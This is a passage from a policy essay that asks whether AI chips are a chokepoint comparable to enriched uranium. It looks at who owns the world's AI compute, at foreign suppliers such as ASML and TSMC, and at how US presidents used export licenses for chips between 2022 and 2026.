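A useful diversion of chips is therefore some 22 to 220 times larger, as a share of the chip stock, than a bomb's worth of uranium is as a share of the uranium stock. This supports the view that chips are a chokepoint, and so does their bulk. Twenty-eight kilograms of uranium metal would fill about a liter and a half. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips in their servers weigh more than 160 metric tons. Radiation detectors at a border can't find chips, but they could also miss highly enriched uranium, since it gives off little radiation and lead can block much of that.

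Still, a smuggler can move 160 tons a few pallets at a time, among millions of legitimate computers. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the Senate he believes people are smuggling machines with Nvidia chips into China. A fraction of a percent is also noticeable only if somebody knows the total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* notes that the count rests on financial reports and analysts' estimates, because companies often don't disclose their sales. Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how many of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025. It estimates 16 million or 12 million, depending on how long installation takes, and the difference is forty times the size of a cluster of 100,000.

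The choice of stock matters even more for uranium. About 1,100 of the 1,240 metric tons are in weapons or available for them, and nobody can buy any of that. States without nuclear weapons hold only about 4 metric tons, all of it under international safeguards. Twenty-eight kilograms is 0.7 percent of those 4 tons, a slightly larger share than 100,000 chips is of the world's chips. So the apparent advantage of chips depends on counting uranium in military arsenals. According to IPFM's figures, international inspectors also see very little of the world's highly enriched uranium. Most of it stays out of other hands because a few governments own it and guard it.

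Chips have no such owner, and their number is rising fast. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and expects similar growth in 2026. If it tripled again in 2027, the total would reach 180 million H100-equivalents, and a cluster of 100,000 would be less than 0.06 percent of it. The stock of highly enriched uranium changes slowly by comparison, and only a few countries still make it for military use.

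The compute used to train the largest language models has also been growing, by four or five times a year, although Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. A smuggler who wanted to keep up with those companies would therefore need a rising share of the world's chips. One who only wanted a model as good as today's best would need a smaller share every year, and that share would shrink further as developers found ways to get the same result from less compute.

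Old chips are also holding their value. In a transcript from the Milken Institute (2026), Huang says that the price of GPUs Nvidia sold four or five years ago is rising. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Epoch AI reports that the cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which is consistent with his claim. This weakens Belfield's argument that chips go out of date so quickly that a supplier can renew its threat with every generation. A company with a stock of older chips that others will pay for can wait longer before it has to buy again.

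### How long a chokepoint might last

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the case without relying on chipmakers. The London institute thinks that American limits on semiconductors made sense in the Cold War, when computing power depended almost entirely on hardware, but that this logic no longer holds for AI. It gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

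The first reason is that demand for the chips is so high that middlemen can make a good living by breaking the rules. Chatham House compares them with the brokers and resellers who have spread spyware despite regional export controls. The second is that developers can improve a model with better algorithms and design as well as with more chips. Chatham House gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. The third is that a country may gain more by getting useful AI into its businesses quickly than by owning the best model, and small models that do one job well don't need the most advanced chips.

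On the second point, Chatham House concedes that export controls seem to limit the computing power of Chinese companies. DeepSeek did well under that limit, but it might have done better with more chips, so its success doesn't show that the controls have no effect. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because serving a whole economy takes many chips even if each model is small, which was Patel's point about the million hackers.

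Presidents serve four-year terms, so a chokepoint that lasted for only one term, though not "permanent", would still be worth a lot to whoever held office then. Chatham House has shown that policy shouldn't assume American chips will always be indispensable, but it hasn't shown that they are dispensable now.

Chatham House would instead have governments limit the compute used in training, control who can query a powerful model, what they can ask and how often, and check the identity of people who use leading systems through the cloud. An evader would have to get around all three measures. Each works through the data centers where the chips are, so the proposal moves the point of control from the sale of the chip to its use. Such controls are harder for a president to impose than export licensing. Chatham House says that they will have gaps unless countries build them together, and that other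 governments hesitate to rely on Washington because its policy keeps changing.

### Gaming cards, personal computers and phones

Most of Huang's billion GPU owners have a graphics card in a home computer. The figure is a round number and Huang's company sells GPUs, but it gives a sense of the scale. If the average card had a fiftieth of an H100's rated speed, a billion of them would match all 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold for AI by the end of 2025.

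A speed limit alone can't separate gaming cards from strategic goods. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, performs about 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 330 × 16 ≈ 5,300, about a third of the H100's. The American export rules of October 2023 set a main threshold of 4,800, which the card exceeded, so Nvidia designed a slightly slower version for China that fell below it.

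Memory limits which models these machines can run. Developers often compress a model to four bits per weight, so a billion weights take up half a gigabyte. The RTX 5090, a newer gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, enough for a model of roughly 50 billion weights with some memory to spare. A phone with 12 gigabytes, which it also needs for its other software, can run a model with a few billion weights. These models are useful for drafting text, translating or sorting photographs, and neither export licensing nor an order to a data center can control a copy that is already on somebody's phone.

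The largest models don't fit on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly available models at around one terabyte, which would take more than thirty RTX 5090s to hold. A rich hobbyist could instead use two of the Apple desktops sold with 512 gigabytes of memory, which could just about hold such a model, though it would run slowly. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, holds it with room to spare and can serve many users at once.

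Training, however, depends on fast connections between chips. An H100 can exchange data with the others in its server at up to 900 gigabytes a second. A good home internet connection that uploads 100 megabits a second is about 70,000 times slower. The billion gaming cards might equal the world's data centers in theoretical computing power, but nobody can train a leading model on them by current methods.

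### Controlling only the data-center chips

Supporters of control reply that the spread of consumer hardware hardly matters. They point out that high-end AI chips are such a small fraction of all chips that a government could leave phones and games consoles alone. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centers.

This reply successfully answers Huang's remark about his children. People can have gaming cards at home while the government licenses clusters of 10,000 processors, much as they can have smoke detectors, many of which contain a little radioactive americium, while the government licenses reactors. The reply works best when the goal is to deny foreigners the means to train a leading model, because that depends on the size of the cluster.

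Restricting data centers does less to control the running of models that already exist. If such a model were dangerous and its weights got out, Barnett thinks governments would have to track even small clusters, which would be far harder than restricting training. He also expects that control through compute would become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were ever enough for training.

The reply also fails to answer the argument about civilian use, because harmless and dangerous work are mixed inside the data centers too. Google says that about half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents machines to outside customers and also runs Google's own models for companies. A president who ordered a cloud company to shut down a building to stop one training run could also cut off any retailers, hospitals and researchers renting machines there. To stop only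 the training run, officials would have to know which machines were doing it, and they would most likely have to get that information from the company that owns the building.

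## The case that companies and foreign suppliers hold the chokepoint

That company is most often Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. The industry calls these five the hyperscalers because they build data centers on a larger scale than anyone else. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71 percent of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Someone who takes the third view of the uranium comparison can therefore accept nearly everything Sastry and colleagues say about how easy chips are to find, count and withhold. The objection is that company managers are best placed to withhold them, and that the firms able to halt production of new chips are mostly in other countries. The evidence for this view comes largely from people who count chips, few of whom write much about uranium.

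### Who owns the chips

No government publishes a register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number and ownership from financial data. It divides the revenue that chip designers report by estimated prices to get a rough number of chips of each type. To work out who bought them, it starts with Nvidia's statement to investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft, for example, about 21 percent of the total, and checks the result against what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. It also credits the hyperscalers with a few more chips per dollar, since they seem to pay 5 to 10 percent less than smaller buyers. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain numbers and reports the middle result.

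Google is well ahead of the other owners, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, which Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of that, so Google depends much less on Nvidia than the other four do. All Chinese companies together own just over 5 percent of the world's total, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer companies that rent out AI chips, has about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Much of the rest belongs to smaller firms of the same kind, some of them in foreign projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". Corporations generally own the chips even in those projects, which national governments champion.

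Epoch AI assigns ownership informally. It may credit a company with chips that outside investors partly own, and it counts some chips before they are installed. Its figures for Oracle are based on little evidence. Even if its estimate for the five hyperscalers were ten percentage points too high, they would still own most of the world's AI compute. The age of the figures is probably a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips was doubling every nine months, so a count from the end of 2025 covers much less computing power than now exists. The hyperscalers' share may also have stopped rising. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other data center customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers.

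### Owners and tenants

The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that build the best-known models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
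| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's company xAI, built its own data centers. The laboratories inside Google and Meta use their parent companies' chips but share them with the rest of the business. The ranges for those two laboratories are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its compute.

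The owner of AI chips can cut off a customer without knowing what the customer was computing. A developer that rents chips can stop a training run or withdraw a model, but it can't keep the owner from renting the same chips to someone else the next day. A president who wants a particular model taken offline would therefore do best to go to its developer, but would have to go to the owner to get the computing power itself.

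Tenants can also change quickly. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for that site and part of another. A large share of xAI's computing power went to a rival without any chip moving or changing owner, so a chip registry like Belfield's might not have recorded the change.

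The hyperscalers may hold a chokepoint as a group, but they compete with one another, and a developer that one of them turns away can try the next. OpenAI relied mainly on Microsoft for years and has since signed with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon. Anthropic is somewhat more exposed. At the end of 2025, Amazon's own Trainium chips on a single campus in Indiana provided around 500,000 H100-equivalents of its compute, which it couldn't have replaced within a week. Each hyperscaler has leverage over the developers that rent from it, but none can shut them out of the market alone. The American government could in principle exert authority over all five, because they are all American companies.

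### What the government owns

In 1946 the American government took ownership of all the fissile material in the country. There seems to be no public estimate of the government's share of AI compute, but a few figures suggest it is very small.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) sorts AI supercomputers around the world by owner. In 2019 public owners had about 60 percent of the computing power in the sample, and the leading machines included the U.S. Department of Energy's Summit and Sierra. By 2025 public owners had about 15 percent and companies about 80 percent, and the rest was in mixed ownership. The sample covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputers, and it probably overstates the public share because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. "Public" also includes universities and foreign governments, so the U.S. government's share must be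 less than 15 percent, and is probably much less.

The largest public machine in the sample, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, built by the private company xAI, in March 2025. The Energy Department has since ordered a larger machine called Solstice. Its *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes a system with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the largest AI supercomputer planned for the department's laboratories. Oracle equipped a Texas site for OpenAI with about the same number of Blackwells, which Epoch AI counts as 250,000 H100-equivalents. On that basis, Solstice would equal a little over 1 percent of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, or one-twentieth of what Google owned. Solstice isn't running yet, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes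 it as still in the early stages of development.

Those figures leave out classified machines, but reporting suggests that these are not enormous. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The Next Web reported that the agencies had been unable to fully install or test the latest AI tools because the government couldn't get enough chips. The White House redirected $800 million from other budgets so that it could start buying before Congress voted. The 1946 Act let a president order the Commission to deliver fissile material to the armed forces, whereas in 2026 the president's intelligence services needed an appropriation and had to wait their turn for chips.

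The Pentagon wants to own much more computing power. DefenseScoop reports that it requested $29.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers and supporting infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* describes another new line in that year's budget, for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", which had received nothing in the two previous years. These sums are large by the government's past standards, but Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request is less than 5 percent of that.

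The government gets much of its AI computing through agreements with private companies. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies that will supply AI for the military's classified networks, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that 11 partners have committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Energy Department's program to apply AI to science, including $1 billion from Nvidia. The Army is leasing unused land on its bases to private developers for 50 years so that they will build data centers there (Bloomberg Government, *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases*, 2026). This reverses the arrangement at Oak Ridge during the Manhattan Project, where private contractors ran enrichment plants that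 the government owned.

OpenAI has urged Congress to change this. In a May 2026 letter, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote that the federal government had "underinvested" in computing capacity. He asked for "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technicians under government control, and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI has an obvious interest, since it sells the models that would run on such machines. But the reserve is a good comparison for what the government is now trying to build, perhaps a better one than uranium, because an oil reserve protects its owner against a shortage while leaving oil companies in control of the oil supply.

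Control depends on legal power as well as ownership. If a president had the same legal power over data centers as the government kept over reactor fuel after 1964, the small share the federal government owns would matter much less. It would still matter when the president wanted computing power for the government's own use, because someone would have to give up machines or build new ones.

### Up the supply chain

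The hyperscalers have suppliers of their own. Google designs the TPU, but it relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make it, and so do most of its competitors for their chips. The World Bank describes compute as monopolized at key points in the supply chain by one firm or a small handful. At three of those points, the dominant firms are foreign:

| Stage | Dominant firms | Share | Government with direct authority |
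|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| Contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips | TSMC | About 90% (2020) | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | About 80% (2025) | South Korea |

The figure for TSMC is old, but the company's dominance has probably not weakened much, since its share of all contract chipmaking had grown to about 70 percent by 2025. In memory, SK Hynix alone sold more than half the world's supply in 2025. Micron, an American company, made most of what the two Korean firms did not. Memory is therefore the only area where an American president could turn to a domestic supplier that already sells in volume, and Micron would need years to replace the Korean firms.

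A government has direct authority over a firm, in the sense used here, when the firm's headquarters and main factories are in its country, so that it can refuse an export license, inspect a plant or change the law. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments all use such powers. ASML needs the Dutch government's permission to export its most advanced machines, and in 2019 that government let ASML's license to ship one to a Chinese chipmaker lapse. It did so after American lobbying, which is evidence that the United States had influence, but also that the decision belonged to the Dutch. In September 2025 Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office there, and suspended the limits two days later. South Korean companies need their government's approval before they transfer certain memory technology abroad.

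Washington claims authority over many of these products under its export rules. It also has influence because all three countries depend on the United States for their defense. And TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where an American president can send inspectors without another government's permission. So the foreign suppliers can't ignore the White House. But the president can do much more to stop them from selling than to make them produce. For example, an American order couldn't reopen Taiwan's factories if an earthquake or a blockade closed them.

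A foreign supplier could severely slow the growth of American AI compute by halting deliveries, but the chips already in American data centers would keep running. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so if deliveries had stopped on the first of January, the world would have finished the year with a third of the compute it actually had. Like the leverage Belfield describes, this leverage lasts only as long as developers want to keep expanding, and at present they want to very badly.

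ASML has the most complete monopoly of the three stages, but it is probably the least useful to someone who needs a result within one term, because a ban on new lithography machines takes years to cause a chip shortage.

### Easy to command, hard to replace

If a few companies do hold most of the chips, some people would see that as an advantage for the executive, because it has few owners to deal with and their buildings can't be moved and are mostly on American soil. About three-quarters of the computing power in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* sample was in the United States in March 2025.

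The order to Anthropic that Emil Michael described shows what the government can do by instructing a single company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licenses before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The order covered models, not chips, but concentration helped the department in the same way. If a thousand small operators had been running those models, the department would have had to find and deal with each one.

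The opposite argument is that the government can't do without these companies. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that AI systems increasingly manage critical work, so a disruption to the data centers that run them can endanger vital national functions. The warning is about spies, saboteurs and equipment failures, but a government-ordered shutdown would have much the same effect on the data centers' users. If a president threatened to close a hyperscaler's data centers, the company's managers might therefore reasonably doubt that the president would do it.

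The spy agencies' shortage is the best example of this weakness. The government wanted chips that the companies had, and the White House responded by seeking $9 billion. Perhaps it had legal means of getting chips ahead of other buyers and preferred not to use them. Either way, a buyer who can't find enough chips elsewhere is in a poor position to punish its suppliers. The companies also choose where to build new data centers. They can't move an existing one out of Virginia, but when the stock of chips triples in a year, most of the chips they will own two years from now have yet to be installed anywhere.

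These arguments concern different kinds of presidential orders, so they conflict less than they seem to. Concentration helps a president who wants something stopped and can bear the side effects, as the Anthropic case suggests. It helps the companies when the president wants something supplied, especially when the government is the customer. Of the four uses of a chokepoint, denial and shutting off are therefore easier for the executive than allocation. Monitoring falls in between, because the companies have most of the information and would have to hand it over, either willingly or under a legal obligation.

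### Where the three cases part

Nearly everyone on all three sides accepts that advanced AI needs many chips and that few firms can make the best ones. They disagree about four things, none of which follows from the uranium comparison.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a licensing system can control who gets AI chips. On the third view, control over chip exports is shared, and the US executive can block them only while the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments agree or give way.

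Whether a chip ban works also depends on how many chips leak through and what the ban is for. A ban meant to keep a large rival short of computing power can succeed despite far more leakage than one meant to keep a terrorist group or a small state from assembling a single cluster.

Huang and Belfield also disagree about how close China is to supplying itself with chips. Good substitutes for American-controlled chips would weaken both the first case and the third, because customers who could use them would have less reason to fear the president, Nvidia or TSMC. But substitutes would do little to help an American developer whose government had ordered its data center closed.

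The five largest owners of AI compute, which hold 71 percent of the world's total, are American companies, so the president does not have to go through a foreign government to deal with them. How much their ownership matters depends on what the law lets the president order. If the president can direct what they do with their chips, owning the chips may protect them about as much as owning reactor fuel protects a power company. Otherwise, the president will have to bargain with them or go to Congress.

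## What presidents have done with export licenses

The president can already control exports of chips under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018. The act directs the president to control exports of goods with both civilian and military uses and gives the Commerce Department most of the daily work. BIS, the bureau that issues the licenses, is headed by a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will, whereas five commissioners ran the Atomic Energy Commission. Two presidents have used these licenses to control exports of AI chips since 2022.

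### How a chip comes under control

BIS decides which chips to control mainly by their speed. Since October 2023, the main threshold has been a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30 percent of an H100's. A lower tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 and covers data center chips with a high enough performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. BIS considers density because a designer could otherwise split one fast processor into several small ones, each below the threshold.

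With fixed thresholds, designers also know exactly what they can still sell. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to perform 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370 (148 × 16), just below the lower tier. Nvidia also gave the chip plenty of fast memory, which TPP doesn't count, so the H20 was much better at inference than you would expect from its TPP.

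A sale of a listed chip may need a license, depending on the destination and the customer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important one here is D:5, the countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults the departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree, the case can go up through committees to the cabinet and finally to the president. Under a published policy, officials presume approval, presume denial or judge each case on its merits. An administration can therefore allow or block more sales by changing that policy, without changing the thresholds for listing chips.

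TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule. If a foreign factory uses American machines or software, or machines made with American technology, BIS treats its product as subject to American licensing. Practically every advanced chip factory does. A listed chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia therefore needs an American license whenever the rules cover Malaysia. The 1946 Act gave the government no comparable power over uranium, since it covered only material under American jurisdiction. The foreign direct product rule works only if foreign manufacturers obey it, but they have strong reasons to, because BIS can cut off violators from American machines and spare parts.

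BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company without issuing a general rule. It sends the company an "is-informed letter" saying that a particular product now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives the letter. BIS can issue general rules quickly too, because ECRA exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments before a rule takes effect. ECRA also exempts it from most of the court review that other agencies face.

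### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

These are the main changes for buyers in China:

| Date | What the executive did | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licenses for the fastest AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extended the requirement to chips redesigned to avoid it | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Required a license for the H20 by letter | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | Agreed to license the H20 for a share of revenue | Looser |
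| January 2026 | Began judging H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licenses for overseas data centers that rent to Chinese companies | Tighter |

In August 2022, President Biden's administration sent Nvidia a letter saying that its A100 and H100 chips needed licenses for export to China. In October, BIS turned the requirement into a general rule for chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the originals but had slower connections. A year later, BIS dropped the connection test, which extended the license requirement to both chips, but the ones Nvidia had already delivered stayed in China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

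The most ambitious use of the power was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It would have required licenses for AI chips almost everywhere in the world, in effect letting Washington allocate compute among countries. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly unrestricted access, most other countries would have had a quota, and arms-embargoed countries would have had almost no access. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models.

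In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, President Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis for the law firm's clients, says that chip companies and American allies had protested against the rule. The promised replacement didn't appear, and the worldwide licensing system stayed in the regulations for eighteen months after the announcement, until BIS formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

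Morrison Foerster adds that during this time nobody was sure which parts of the Diffusion Rule still applied, since some had merely restated older guidance. BIS issued its own guidance on May 31, 2026, which critics read as an admission that a rule had gone unenforced. If they were right, the executive had loosened the controls without publicly deciding to. Neither Congress nor a foreign government can easily see this kind of discretion. It is also a poor way to exercise leverage, because a threat has little effect once people notice that nobody is carrying it out.

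### Charging for a license

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 to China with another letter to Nvidia. The company wrote off $4.5 billion, largely for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licenses after all, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent.

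Lawyers raised two objections. First, the Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," and the Supreme Court reads this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge rose with the value of the cargo, whereas a genuine fee would have reflected the cost of the service. A percentage of revenue has the same defect. Second, ECRA forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. The administration could reply that the companies agreed to pay, though they had little choice if they wanted to export. The objections matter less in practice than they should because Nvidia and AMD, the companies best placed to sue, wanted the licenses.

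There was also a policy objection to taking 15 percent of the price of H20s. ECRA lets the government withhold chips for national security and foreign policy reasons. If H20s would help China's military, the payment doesn't reduce that danger, and if they wouldn't, the government had little reason to withhold them.

In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to a much more powerful chip, the H200. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and the government would take 25 percent. The H200 has about the same TPP as the H100, and nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 a BIS rule moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory below a set speed from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The rule covers the H200 but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Sellers had to show that American customers would not face shortages, and an independent laboratory in the United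 States had to test the chips before they went to China.

The testing condition also solved a legal problem. Because it brought chips from Taiwan into the United States on their way to China, the government could collect its 25 percent as a tariff on imports, which the Constitution permits. This is probably easier to defend than a share of export revenue, but a court might still ask whether a tariff is really on imports when the chips enter the country only because an export license requires them to.

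According to Lawfare, the administration thinks the United States does better by selling chips to China, earning billions of dollars for American companies and a quarter of the proceeds for the Treasury, than by leaving the market to Chinese manufacturers. Both parties had believed the opposite for years, and the policy changed without any change in statute.

A president can license chip sales to China but cannot make customers buy, and the licensed sales have brought in disappointingly little money. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported sales of only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15 percent of that would be $7.5 million. The H200 did not restore the business. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling the licensed H200s and tells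 investors to expect no revenue from China, although it made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

### Renting instead of buying

Through all these changes, a Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could rent one in another country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a BIS advisory opinion of January 2009. BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, because no hardware, code or controlled technology reached the customer, and it confirmed this view in 2014. Few people thought of rented computing as a strategic good when BIS issued these opinions. By the 2020s, the opinions meant that a Chinese company could legally train a model on American-made chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example.

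BIS announced a rule against this in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on November 19. The rule requires a license to export, re-export or transfer a chip if the supplier knows that it will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Renting still doesn't count as an export. Under American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by declining to ask.

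Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer is headquartered. Johnson describes it as restricting sales to data centers in arms-embargoed countries, but according to Morrison Foerster's more detailed account, the data center can be anywhere. A data center in Norway is covered if enough of its compute goes to a Chinese company, or to a Singaporean subsidiary whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

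"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP. In H100s, at about 15,800 each, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760,

or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. In Blackwell chips, which Epoch AI counts as about two and a half H100s each, it is roughly 300.

This is well under a tenth of the 10,000 chips that Barnett gives as the lower figure for training a leading model. A Chinese company could still stay within the limit and repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which impressed the world around the start of 2025, though it couldn't come close to the leading runs of late 2026. DeepSeek said the V3 run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so it would take five months on 760 chips.

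Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among neighboring buildings, because the rule counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources and balance workloads. It apparently does not count together the chips one customer rents at unconnected sites. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of twenty unrelated operators would have 14,000 chips. It could not easily train one large model on them, but it could run finished models for a great many users. The rule therefore restricts training much more than inference, as chip controls generally do.

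Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but someone has to check that these companies aren't using the chips to train a language model instead, and the data center's operator is better placed to do that than BIS.

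The rule also covers chips that American companies sold long ago. American export rules ordinarily exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content by value, but re-exporters can't rely on that exemption if anyone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, according to Morrison Foerster. Owners also need a license if they repurpose their chips to serve Chinese customers above the limit. Data centers that were already serving those customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

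BIS's leverage over a foreign server owner comes from the owner's need for the next generation of American chips. BIS cannot turn off a server in Malaysia, and the owner may have no assets in the United States. Belfield's argument about chips going out of date works better here than it does against China itself, since a company that rents out the latest hardware can't wait very long for a delivery. BIS has also asserted in the rule that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, which is hard to reconcile with its opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster calls the assertions contestable, but they still give operators another reason to cooperate, because few companies want to dispute the question with the agency that licenses their supplies.

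### Five more countries and one exemption

The rule's other main part requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an arms embargo. The government says these countries present a higher than normal risk that someone will divert the chips elsewhere. BIS also restored the license requirements that had applied to a wider group of countries before the Diffusion Rule.

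Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries don't need the new licenses for the five countries. Their suppliers only have to send BIS a report, which Stan says is due monthly. Amazon can therefore fill a data center in Malaysia with chips without a license, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one to buy the same chips.

The exemption is defensible because American companies have a lot to lose if they break American law, and BIS can question their managers without going through another government. But it also steers the growth of computing in those countries toward the hyperscalers, which already own most of the world's AI compute. This is convenient for the executive as long as it can give orders to the hyperscalers. The five governments can most easily get AI chips on their soil by letting an American company own them.

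They also have reason to cooperate with enforcement. Stan reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible penalties include import restrictions, new license requirements and the Entity List, a register of foreign organizations that need a license to receive American goods. The November rule makes companies investigate their own customers, which provides similar information to the inspections that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted, though the rule doesn't create those inspections.

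### A rule that BIS did not write

BIS (2026) said when it announced the rule that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

The National Security Council is part of the president's own staff, and the Treasury isn't one of the departments that BIS normally consults about licenses. So the White House could take the drafting of a technical rule away from BIS, which had the expertise, and give it to people it preferred. BIS then issued the rule under its own legal authority, and no official had grounds to refuse. Truman had to go through the Atomic Energy Commission, so on this one point a president controls chip exports more tightly than Truman controlled uranium.

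The announcement may also reflect a disagreement between executive departments. Agencies don't usually tell the public that somebody else wrote their rules, and BIS may have wanted companies to know whom to blame. Commerce, which also promotes American exports, had spent the previous year loosening controls. BIS didn't say what Trump personally decided, but the episode suggests that when departments disagree, the outcome depends on which has the White House's backing, and that a company that has won over one department can't count on the policy lasting.

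The timing also suggests a political motive. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China (he has since returned to the job). The scandal may well explain why the rule came out that week and took effect before anyone outside the government could comment, though it can't have been the origin of the idea, because lawyers had long been waiting for a rule on remote access. The public can comment until January 19, 2027.

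### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

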